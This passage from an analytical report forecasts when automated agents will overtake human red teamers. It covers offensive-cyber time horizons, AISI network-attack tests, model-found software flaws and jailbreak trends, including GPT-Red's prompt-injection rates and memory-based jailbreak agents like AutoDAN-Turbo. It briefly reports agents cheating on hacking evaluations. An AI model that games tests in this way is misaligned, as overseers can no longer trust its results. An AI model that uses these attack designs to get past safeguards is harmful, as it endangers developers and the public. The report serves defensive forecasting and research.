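The choice of tasks can matter even more. In July 2025, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) estimated that the best models had a horizon of six minutes at 50% success and that horizons were doubling about every five months. AISI's estimate for the same period was over an hour. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, which moves the forecast by nearly 16 months when the doubling time *T* is 4.7 months. Peters later acknowledged in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) that the July study gave models only one attempt, relied heavily on AI to estimate human times, and took all its longer tasks from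 hacking contests.

Lyptus Research, a safety research company, repeated the exercise in 2026 with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex could complete tasks of about three hours with 50% success. Models would reach 20-hour tasks 27 months later on the longer trend and 16 months later on the recent one. The recent trend is probably the better guide because most of the older models predate training in step-by-step reasoning, but it is based on fewer models.

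| Estimate | Period covered | Success rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | About five years | 50% | 5 months |
| AISI, late 2025 | From 2023 | 50% | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus, 2026 | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months |

All these figures also depend on how long researchers let the model work. They usually set a limit in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Lyptus gave models two million tokens per task. When it let GPT-5.3 Codex retry the tasks it had failed with a limit of ten million, the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*. Some of that gain may come from the second attempt rather than the larger limit.

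AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a similar effect. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lifted the best models' time horizon from about two hours to about 14 hours. Long tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts them off first. Newer models also gain more from a higher limit, which makes the trend over the past year about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens. If the same adjustment applied to the 4.7-month estimate, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months.

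Low token limits are useful for comparing old and new models on the same terms. But for forecasting parity, it's better to use the budget a red team would spend, and 50 million tokens may cost much less than a professional's time.

### A 20-hour attack and a harder network

AISI's test "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, with 32 steps from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, far longer than the one-hour tasks of mid-2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the attack in six of ten attempts,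 and GPT-5.5 had finished it in three. Mythos Preview's rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time.

The Last Ones provides a rough check on the extrapolations. Starting from a one-hour horizon in mid-2025, AISI's eight-month doubling time would have put 50% success on 20-hour tasks in about mid-2028, and a doubling time of 4.7 months would have put it in early 2027. A model passed 50% on The Last Ones in May 2026, about 11 months after the starting point, which corresponds to a doubling time of only two and a half months.

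Much of that apparent speed comes from the larger token budget. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and reports that no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million. The increase from two hours to 14 is 2.8 doublings. If all of it applied here, better models would account for only the remaining 1.5 doublings in 11 months, which is close to the original eight-month trend. But older models gain less from extra tokens, so the real pace was probably between that trend and the apparent one. One task with an estimated human time isn't enough to determine the pace, especially since the attacker starts with a foothold inside the network and nobody defends it.

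AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, December 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs, which implies a true success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives that model's median time as 15.4 hours and median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the $60 an hour that the Stanford study used for professionals, $168 would pay for less than three hours of work.

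The test was still easier than a real intrusion. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. These conditions limit what the test shows about attacks on a defended company, but they matter less for red teaming, where the owner can remove the safeguards and permit the attack.

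Zero Energy also shows how quickly the result on one test can change. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, from the security company Irregular, reports a similar change in 2025, when success on its hardest tasks stayed near zero until the middle of the year and reached about 60% by late autumn. If the odds of success halve when task length doubles, going from 5% to 60% takes 4.8 doublings, or 23 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. The models Irregular tested did it in about half a year. Either success on these tasks depends more steeply on ability than this assumption implies, or the models improved in a jump. Irregular also changed the agents' set-ups during that time. In any case, forecasters should expect agents to go from rarely passing a test to nearly always passing it within one or two model releases.

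These dates apply to the leading companies. UK AISI estimated in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that in a joint British and American test that July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a network attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. A small security company without special access to a closed model may therefore reach parity several months after a leading developer.

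### Counting flaws in real software

Tests with known answers can be unrepresentative, so the flaws that models find in software people use are also useful evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic credited Claude Opus 4.6 with finding about 500 flaws. In April, it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to the stronger Mythos Preview, and began a large search of open-source software. By 2 November, Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 6,009 confirmed flaws. This is 12 times as many in nine months, or a doubling about every two and a half months.

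The figure is a misleading measure of how fast models are improving, because it also depends on how much software Anthropic scans, how many people check the results, and which stage of the process a forecaster counts. The table uses the definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The May figures come from Help Net Security, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026), and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

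| Stage | What it means | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Claude produced a crash or suspected a flaw, before any check | 23,019 | 37,966 | 7.5 months |
| Confirmed | Reviewers judged the flaw to be real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.0 months |
| Reported | Someone sent the finding to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 months |
| Patched | The maintainers released a fix after the report | – | 629 | – |

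Confirmed flaws grew much faster than candidates because reviewers were working through a backlog. They had examined only 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates by November. The number of confirmed flaws would have gone up even if the models had stopped improving in May.

These totals are cumulative, so fitting an exponential curve to them is especially risky. Between May and November, reviewers confirmed about 790 flaws a month. At that rate, Anthropic's total of confirmed flaws would reach about 15,500 by November 2027. If the total instead doubled every two and a half months, it would reach about 167,000 by then. The second forecast depends on reviewing capacity growing as fast as the count did while Anthropic was setting up the programme, which seems unlikely.

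Candidates are a more direct measure of what the models produce, but their number has not grown steadily either. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives a total of 26,153 candidates in late August. Anthropic therefore added about 1,000 a month over the summer and more than 5,000 a month in the autumn. The acceleration could be due to better models or to a decision to scan more projects.

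Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they examined as real, but these include flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic asks reviewers to prioritize serious findings, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The number of real flaws among all the candidates could be anywhere from 6,009, the number already confirmed, to about 37,600 if every unexamined candidate is real. Some reported flaws are not among those confirmed, because Anthropic sent 3,225 straight to maintainers without outside review. Its November totals for reports were lower than October's, mainly because it had discovered that many of its findings were duplicates.

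Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found other discrepancies. In August the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger listed only 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity also cites Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl. Of five Mythos findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. If 94.2% of findings were valid in every project, a result that bad would be extremely unlikely. The simplest explanation is that the rate varies a lot between projects, and curl's developers have already removed most of the flaws that are easy to find.

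Patched flaws are the most convincing evidence, since maintainers rarely write fixes for problems that do not exist. They are also the slowest to appear, because maintainers have limited time for repairs. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* explains that researchers also usually keep a flaw private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Counts of public flaws therefore reflect what models could do some months earlier.

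Other finders have published much less data that a forecaster could add to the series. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model discovered several new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, but gives no total. XBOW's bounty reports from 2025 cover companies' own websites and applications, so they are not directly comparable. For now, the count mostly measures Anthropic's programme. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the company put more than $100 million into it, and that sceptics saw GPT-5.5 perform about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. If they are right, another company could have produced a similar count by spending as much.

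The larger problem for forecasting parity is that the count has no human baseline, since nobody gave expert reviewers the same projects and budget. A more useful series would count the distinct severe flaws, confirmed by outsiders, that each new model finds in a fixed set of programs at a fixed cost. A team of professionals could search the same programs once to provide the human baseline.

### Whether the trends carry over to jailbreaks

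Neither series measures jailbreaking, so a forecaster who wants to use them for it needs a reason to think that progress in vulnerability discovery predicts progress in jailbreaking.

Trends in automated vulnerability discovery may help forecast automated red teaming because agents that attack software and agents that attack safeguards run on the same general-purpose models. Anthropic's Anvil, for example, improved when it got a stronger model. The two tasks also require overlapping skills. Constantin reports that on Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. An agent has to do much the same to work out which part of a request a safeguard classifier is blocking.

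The timing is also consistent with general progress in hacking having improved automated red teaming. UK AISI published an automated method for finding universal jailbreaks in February 2026, hacking ability then jumped, and Anthropic's agent had beaten the best bounty entries by October. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes improving the company's safeguards with universal jailbreaks that it found through intensive automated red teaming. But developers were also building better attack agents over this period, so the timing alone cannot show that general progress in hacking was the cause.

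The main argument against extrapolating these trends to red teaming is that an agent can verify some software flaws more easily than harmful model outputs. An agent looking for memory errors can run the program and see whether it crashes. While researchers at Anthropic were checking and submitting the first flaw that Claude found in the Firefox browser, Claude discovered another fifty inputs that crashed it. A working demonstration also makes the human check faster, according to Cloudflare's account in VPNCentral's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious security flaws*. But when a model gives dangerous advice about biology, there is no crash to detect, so someone has to decide whether the answer is correct, detailed and harmful, and the agent itself may not know.

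False alarm rates matter more as agents make more attempts. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 answers, of which ten are severe jailbreaks. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of the others will raise about 100 false alarms, while a program that makes the same mistake once in 10,000 will raise about one. If both catch all ten jailbreaks, specialists will have to read about 110 flagged answers from the judge but only about 11 from the program.

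AISI has some direct evidence that feedback affects the trend. More computing power helped most on tasks where agents could check their own work, such as code, hacking and mathematics. On HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. If biology jailbreaking levels off in the same way, extrapolating from a hacking trend measured with large budgets will overestimate how fast agents improve at it.

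The contrast is not sharp, however. A crash establishes that a bug exists, but people still have to judge its severity. The gap between Claude's ratings and the maintainers' shows how difficult that is. Agents can also satisfy a mechanical check without doing what the tester intended. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Jailbreaking also provides some mechanical feedback, since the agent can tell at once whether a classifier blocked its request, even if it cannot tell how good the resulting answer is.

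A program can score many tests of safeguards without a judge of harmful text, for example by checking whether a prompt injection made an assistant send a file or whether a jailbroken model completed a hacking task. The software trends should carry over best to these tests. They are a less reliable guide for biology and chemistry, where Anvil's success shows that agents can do well but gives little idea of how quickly they will improve.

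Trends in software vulnerability discovery may be a weaker guide to red teaming when agents have less access to their target, even where success is easy to check. Most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard are in open-source programs, whose code an agent can read in full. Outsiders attacking a commercial model lack its developer's inside access, so the software trend is a better guide to what developers' own agents will find than to what bounty hunters' agents will find.

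Researchers could test the link between hacking and jailbreaking ability by running successive general-purpose models in the same attack agent against one fixed set of safeguards. If each model's hacking horizon predicted its success at finding jailbreaks, forecasters could convert one trend into the other with some confidence. Without such a test, it is safer to infer from the hacking trend only that jailbreaking agents will keep improving as models do, and to estimate the speed from jailbreak results.

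## Allowing for targets that become harder to attack

Success rates at jailbreaking are a poor measure of how fast agents are improving, because the targets change too. An agent can overtake human red teamers because it gets better or because people stop succeeding against stronger safeguards.

Suppose an expert has one 40-hour week to find a jailbreak. An agent works at a tenth of the expert's rate, but its owner runs 50 copies for the same week, which together do the equivalent of 200 hours of expert work. If both sides succeed at a constant rate, each side's chance of success is 1 − e^(−*w*/*h*), where *w* is its work in expert hours and *h* is the average expert time per jailbreak.

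| Average expert time per jailbreak | Expert's chance | Agent's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 99.7% | Almost 100% |
| 70 hours | 44% | 94% |
| 700 hours | 6% | 25% |

The agent and the human red teamers are the same in every row. They tie on the easiest target, and the agent leads by about 50 percentage points on the next. On the hardest, its lead shrinks to 19 points, although it is more than four times as likely to succeed as the humans. A forecaster who was shown the first two rows as results from successive years might wrongly conclude that agents had improved. On an even harder target, both sides would find nothing and tie again.

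To separate the two causes, testers would need to run old and new agents against old and new targets, and have people attack the same targets. Nobody has published a full set of such results. The available studies test human experts or one trained agent against several targets, or compare many pairs of models.

### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

AISI recorded how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each of two unnamed leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system and more than seven hours for the later one, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

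Part of the increase arose because the experts used an already public weakness against the earlier system but had to develop a new attack for the later one. The 10 minutes for the earlier system exclude the time someone else spent discovering that weakness, so the total effort needed for the two systems may have differed by less than a factor of 40. But the experts had probably become more skilled in the meantime, which would make the factor of 40 an underestimate.

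In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the work of AISI's red team, Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric" and gives other comparisons that show how much expert time depends on the target.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, different kinds of request | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological misuse |
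| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

Open-weight models are also quick to break, because an attacker who has the model can remove its refusals and switch off any separate monitor. A forecaster who compares one developer's 2025 model with another's 2026 model could therefore mistake a difference between companies for a trend.

A 40-fold rise in six months would mean the expert time needed doubled about every five weeks. After another year at that rate, a universal jailbreak would take about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI promised regular new editions, but its blog listed no second one by late October 2026. The closest updates concern hacking and do not fit such a steep trend.

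In May, the Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, often within hours, and that these seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact. AISI's testers could see the exact wording of the safeguard policy, the monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, so an outsider would probably have needed longer.

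These results may still be consistent with a steep rise in the expert time needed to break biology safeguards, which developers have worked harder to strengthen. Bounty hunters tried for a long time to break Anthropic's classifiers and failed, which suggests such a rise. But expert time for biology is weak evidence of how long people will remain useful for testing other kinds of safeguard.

The GPT-5.6 tests also allow a rough comparison between experts and automation. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best jailbreak it found let an attacker complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, compared with 83% with the blocking switched off. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, an attacker using the same jailbreak completed none of the tasks.

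AISI's experts therefore seem to have been ahead of OpenAI's automated search in mid-2026, a few months before Anthropic announced Anvil's results. The comparison is loose because OpenAI does not report what share of CyberGym tasks AISI's jailbreaks completed. AISI's team also uses automation. The Star describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to another model that had refused a request.

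Two months later, by contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that four private red-teaming organisations had found no jailbreak of its next flagship model that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. This could be an early case of people failing against a target that automation can still break. However, the private organisations also used automated methods, and OpenAI's searches had access to the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. OpenAI does not specify whether the jailbreaks it found would have met the criteria it set for the outside organisations.

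### Predicting success from a capability gap

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied how an attack's success depends on the attacker and the target together. They tested 22 attacker models, with their refusals removed, against 29 targets, more than 600 pairs in all. Each attacker used four published methods that imitate how people write jailbreaks.

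The researchers took 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and allowed up to 25 attempts at each. A separate judge model classified each attempt as a success or a failure. For each pair, the researchers used the best of the four methods and recorded the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded.

They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. To compare scores, they converted each one to a logit:

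logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so moving from 98% to 99% counts about as much as moving from 50% to 67%. The capability gap δ is the difference between the two logits:

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

For each target, the researchers then fitted a straight line:

logit(success rate) = *k*δ + *b*

Converted back into percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve:

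success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*k*δ + *b*)))

The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. The median line across targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, which gives 31% success at equal capability.

To forecast human red teaming, Panfilov and colleagues treated a person as an attacker with a fixed MMLU-Pro score of 89.8%. Against a target that scores 95%, the calculation runs as follows:

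1. The person's logit is ln(0.898 / 0.102), or about 2.18.
2. The target's logit is ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.94.
3. The gap δ is about −0.77.
4. The logit of the success rate is 1.73 × (−0.77) − 0.79, or about −2.12.
5. The predicted success rate is 1 / (1 + e^2.12), or about 11%.

The same person would succeed on 64% of requests against a target that scores 80%, but on only 0.7% against one that scores 99%. Panfilov and colleagues therefore predict that people and any other attackers whose capability stays fixed will become ineffective as models improve.

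Under this model, an agent overtakes a person when its own score passes 89.8%, whatever they are attacking, because the target's score cancels out when the formula for one attacker is subtracted from the formula for the other. The falling success rate therefore does not by itself show when agents will overtake people. An agent that scores 93% would succeed 78% of the time on the 80% target, compared with 64% for the person, and 20% of the time on the 95% target, compared with 11%. In both cases, the agent's odds of success are about twice the person's.

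Agents have an advantage as targets improve because they can run on the improved models. An agent as capable as the newest target would keep succeeding on about 31% of requests, while a person's success rate would keep falling. The formula therefore predicts that agents' lead will widen even if nobody develops better attack methods.

The forecast is sensitive to the assumed human score of 89.8%. If the score were 80%, people would succeed against the 95% target only 3% of the time, compared with 31% if it were 95%. The best attacker in the study scored about 62%, so the researchers had no data on attackers at the level they assigned to people. An exam score is also an odd measure of a red teamer's skill, because a red teamer may know little chemistry but a great deal about how models fail.

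People's ability to attack models can change too. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people carry a newly discovered exploit from one task to the next, which none of their four methods did. People can also use AI tools, which improve along with the targets. The researchers also note that training a weak model specifically to attack could break the pattern. OpenAI's GPT-Red may be an example, since after such training it outperformed GPT-5.5, which had not been trained to attack, at stealing data from a coding agent.

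### Capability or defensive effort

The forecast assumes that more capable models are harder to break. AISI found little evidence of this using attacks from a public contest it ran with Gray Swan. Models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, accounted for about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted those attacks (R² = 0.097). In contrast, Panfilov and colleagues report an R² of 0.83 between a target's capability and the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against it.

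Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of models. Panfilov and colleagues tested models ranging from a one-billion-parameter Llama to OpenAI's o3, and capability explains more of the variation when the models' capabilities differ more. But if the two studies were otherwise alike, the spread in capability among AISI's models would have to be only about a seventh as large to lower the R² from 0.83 to 0.097. Such a narrow range seems unlikely to be the whole explanation.

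The studies also measured resistance differently. AISI averaged the success rates of human-written attacks, while Panfilov and colleagues used the best result from attacker models of limited ability. Being far more capable than a weak attacker model may not protect a target much against a skilled person. The figure of 0.83 also excludes four early Llama models that were much harder to break than expected from their capability.

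Those four models support AISI's view that defensive effort matters more than capability. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the developer's safety training made them unusually resistant, though it also made the Llama 2 models refuse some harmless requests. Later Llama models were more capable but returned to the general trend. Davies similarly attributes the largest increases in the time experts need to break a model to companies' targeted investment in safeguards, and thinks capability contributed only modestly.

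A July 2026 test of four leading models gives similar evidence. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI describes a toolkit that automatically combined known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to the models under identical conditions. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and estimated what an attacker would spend to find one.

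Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every domain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The toolkit found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. By that estimate, the most resistant models would cost at least 240 times as much to break as the least resistant. All four were leading models of the same period, so differences in general capability are unlikely to explain the gap. FAR.AI attributes it to more than a year of investment in layered defences.

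The costs apply only to an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit, and the researchers deliberately left some attacks out of the test. For some models, expert knowledge increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The leaderboard is better evidence of how developers differ than of how long any of these models would withstand an expert's attacks.

Despite these results, capability may still help models resist attacks. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, and neither AISI nor Panfilov and colleagues could hold one constant while varying the other. Separating the two effects would require a developer to give models of different sizes the same safety training and have the same attackers test them all.

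For now, a forecaster can use the capability-gap study with some confidence to predict that better models will be better attackers. The study is less useful for predicting how resistant the next target will be, which depends more on what its developer spends on safeguards and which harms the developer chooses to guard against. People could keep succeeding for years against a poorly defended model while failing against a well-defended one released the same week.

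### GPT-Red against successive models

OpenAI has published the clearest record of an automated attacker becoming less effective against newer models. By the end of its training, the attacker, GPT-Red, could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and only 0.05% of its direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. A direct injection comes from a user trying to override the developer's instructions, unlike an indirect one, which is placed in material the agent reads.

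| Attack | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| One class of direct injection found by an early GPT-Red | GPT-5.1: over 95% | GPT-5.6 Sol: under 10% |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.01% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |

These success rates are per attempt, so they cannot be compared with the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red beat GPT-5.1. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, GPT-Red would need about 18 indirect injections for an even chance of breaking GPT-5.6 Sol and about 330 for GPT-6 Astra. With direct injections, it would need about 1,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The real numbers could be much higher if the successes come from a few weak scenarios.

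The decline mostly reflects better defences. GPT-Red had finished training before OpenAI used it to harden GPT-5.6, so it could not learn to beat the new model. OpenAI also reports that it found new threats that broke existing models as it continued to scale up self-play. A retrained attacker might therefore regain much of its earlier success, as previous versions did when their defenders learned to resist them.

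### Resistance that does not carry over

A model trained against GPT-Red learns from the attacks GPT-Red tends to write, so it gets no direct practice at resisting approaches GPT-Red never tries. The model may learn a general rule, such as ignoring instructions in a web page, or it may learn to recognise GPT-Red's style.

Training can harden a model unevenly across types of attack. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, but OpenAI later found that it safely refused only 5.8% of a set of high-risk biology jailbreaks. These figures exaggerate the difference, because OpenAI had attacker models write the jailbreaks to break earlier GPT models and tested GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. But OpenAI had also found at launch that the model resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did, so the training that greatly improved its resistance to prompt injection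 apparently did little against jailbreaks.

A model can also gain more resistance to some prompt injections than to others. Gray Swan tested OpenAI's models with 1,810 attacks selected from its 2026 contests. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, those figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a fall by a factor of 3.5. The success rate of GPT-Red's indirect injections fell by a factor of 18 between the same two models. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were different, but GPT-6 Astra seems to have gained much more resistance to GPT-Red, which OpenAI trains against, than to attacks from other sources.

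However, training can also protect a model against unfamiliar attackers. GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the same high-risk biology jailbreaks, and half of the prompts in that test came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training. The model also resisted unfamiliar attackers that adapted over several turns better than its predecessors did. These attackers were OpenAI's own, so an outsider with different ideas might succeed more often.

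Attackers who can adapt are a more important test than fixed attacks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that the models blocked almost all harmful requests that used fixed disguises, and that most of the remaining successes came from attackers that revised their attempts. Replaying old attacks against a new model will therefore underestimate the attackers, whether they are agents or humans.

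When a developer trains its models on its own agent's attacks, later comparisons between that agent and people are biased against the agent. Each time OpenAI trains a model on GPT-Red's attacks, it reduces GPT-Red's success more than that of people who attack in other ways. GPT-Red's lead on GPT-5.1 could therefore shrink or reverse on GPT-6 Astra without GPT-Red becoming any less skilled. If a developer instead trained its model on bounty submissions, a comparison between new bounty hunters and an agent would be biased against the bounty hunters.

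A fairer test would use a newly released model, give human red teamers time to study it, and let the agent's developer retrain the agent on that model. The tester would also run the red teamers and the agent on an unchanged older model, to show whether the agent had improved or the new model was harder for people to attack.

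## Measuring what memory and strategy libraries add

An agent can get better at attacking an unchanged target by keeping useful information from earlier attacks. Several research groups report that memory made their agents much more successful. But agents with memory have often had more practice than their rivals, and sometimes they run on better models. A forecaster needs to know how much of the gain remains after correcting for these differences, and how long it lasts once developers start fixing the weaknesses the agent has recorded.

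### What an agent keeps

A strategy library leaves the agent's model unchanged, unlike the reinforcement learning that produced GPT-Red. It may hold full records of successful attacks, named strategies, lessons from failures, statistics on what has worked, or tools and code. A full record has the most detail but may suit only the original target. A strategy applies more widely, but the agent has to turn it into a new attack each time.

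An entry typically goes through four stages:

1. Storing. A judge scores an attack, and a model writes down what happened or what made the difference.
2. Retrieving. The store soon holds more than the agent can usefully read, so a program selects a few entries. It usually converts the new task and each entry into lists of numbers called embeddings, which are close together when two texts have similar meanings.
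3. Applying. The agent reads the selected entries and writes an attack for the current target.
4. Revising. The result changes the entry's record, and repeated failures may lower its ranking or remove it.

An agent that revises its own guidance carelessly can write its bad habits into it. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its experience in a single guidance document. In every setting tested, the agent did better with this document than with general guidance written by people or with no guidance. But the agent's model tended to favour some tools even when they didn't work. When the researchers removed the step that identified which tool had made the difference, that bias got into the document and performance fell by 5.7 points.

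### Libraries of jailbreaking strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early strategy library. Its agent starts without any strategies and builds the library from its own attempts. When one attempt scores higher than another, a model describes what changed and records it as a strategy, with a name, a definition and an example. The agent stores the strategy under the target's reply to the weaker attempt. If a target later gives a similar reply, the agent looks up the strategies stored there, giving priority to those that raised the score most. If it finds only strategies that have done badly, it is instructed to avoid them and try something new.

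AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 88.5% of requests against a version of GPT-4 Turbo. Adding seven published human strategies raised this to 93.4% and cut failures by about 43%. The agent therefore achieved most of its success without the human strategies.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoRedTeamer* that building the library took 60,000 model queries, compared with eight per request when the agent later attacked Llama 3.1 70B. Spread over the 240 requests in their test, building the library adds 250 queries per request, for a total of about 258. If the library were used for 60,000 requests, building it would add only one query per request.

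Zhou and colleagues built a different kind of library. One of their agents reads research papers on jailbreaking, turns promising methods into code and keeps those that pass a trial. A second agent picks methods for each request, using records of similar cases and of how often each method or combination has worked. The library took only 82 queries to build, not counting the work that went into the papers.

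Against GPT-4o, AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 69% of requests with its memory and 43% without it. It also used fewer queries with memory, 16 per request instead of 24, so extra attempts during the test cannot explain the gain. When it had to choose methods at random, it succeeded only 12% of the time. The model's judgement about which method to use therefore added about 31 points, slightly more than the 26 points that memory added.

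### Memory in agents that attack software

Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RedCodeAgent*, applied the idea to attacks on AI coding agents. RedCodeAgent stores only its successes. Each entry contains the whole exchange with the target, the tools RedCodeAgent used and why, how long they took, and a short reflection. To choose entries for a new task, a program scores each one:

score = *s*₁ + *s*₂ − 0.02*L*

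Here *s*₁ is the similarity between the general scenarios of the stored and new tasks, *s*₂ is the similarity between their specific descriptions, and *L* is the number of steps the stored attack took. Suppose one entry has similarities of 0.80 and 0.70 and took four steps, while another has 0.85 and 0.75 but took 12. The first scores 1.42 and the second 1.36, so the shorter attack ranks higher although it is slightly less relevant. RedCodeAgent reads the three entries with the highest scores.

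RedCodeAgent ran 810 test cases in random order with its memory on and then off. Without memory, its success rate fell from 70.3% to 61.2% against one coding agent and from 77.8% to 68.0% against another. The same requests succeeded 55.5% and 56.7% of the time with no jailbreak. Memory therefore accounted for 61% of RedCodeAgent's improvement over the plain requests against the first agent and 46% against the second.

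Most of this benefit seems to come from memories of very similar tasks. The test covered 27 scenarios with 30 cases each. Letting RedCodeAgent use memories from other scenarios made it slightly less successful against one target and slightly more successful against the other. Loading 36 past successes before the test did not help, probably because RedCodeAgent soon found equally good examples itself. A red team that tests many versions of one product should gain more from this kind of memory than one that moves to an unfamiliar product each month.

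He, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Co-RedTeam*, tested memory in a system that finds and exploits software flaws. The memory has three stores. The first holds vulnerability patterns, including clues that turned out to be misleading. The second holds general strategies, both successful and unsuccessful. The third holds commands and scripts, with corrections for those that failed. Whenever an agent queries the memory, a similarity search returns the three most relevant entries.

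The table compares the effect of memory with that of a newer model. BountyBench has separate tests for finding flaws and exploiting them.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro, no memory | Gemini 2.5 Pro, memory | Gemini 3 Pro, memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 50.0% | 59.1% | 63.7% |
| BountyBench, exploiting | 40.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| BountyBench, finding | 7.5% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
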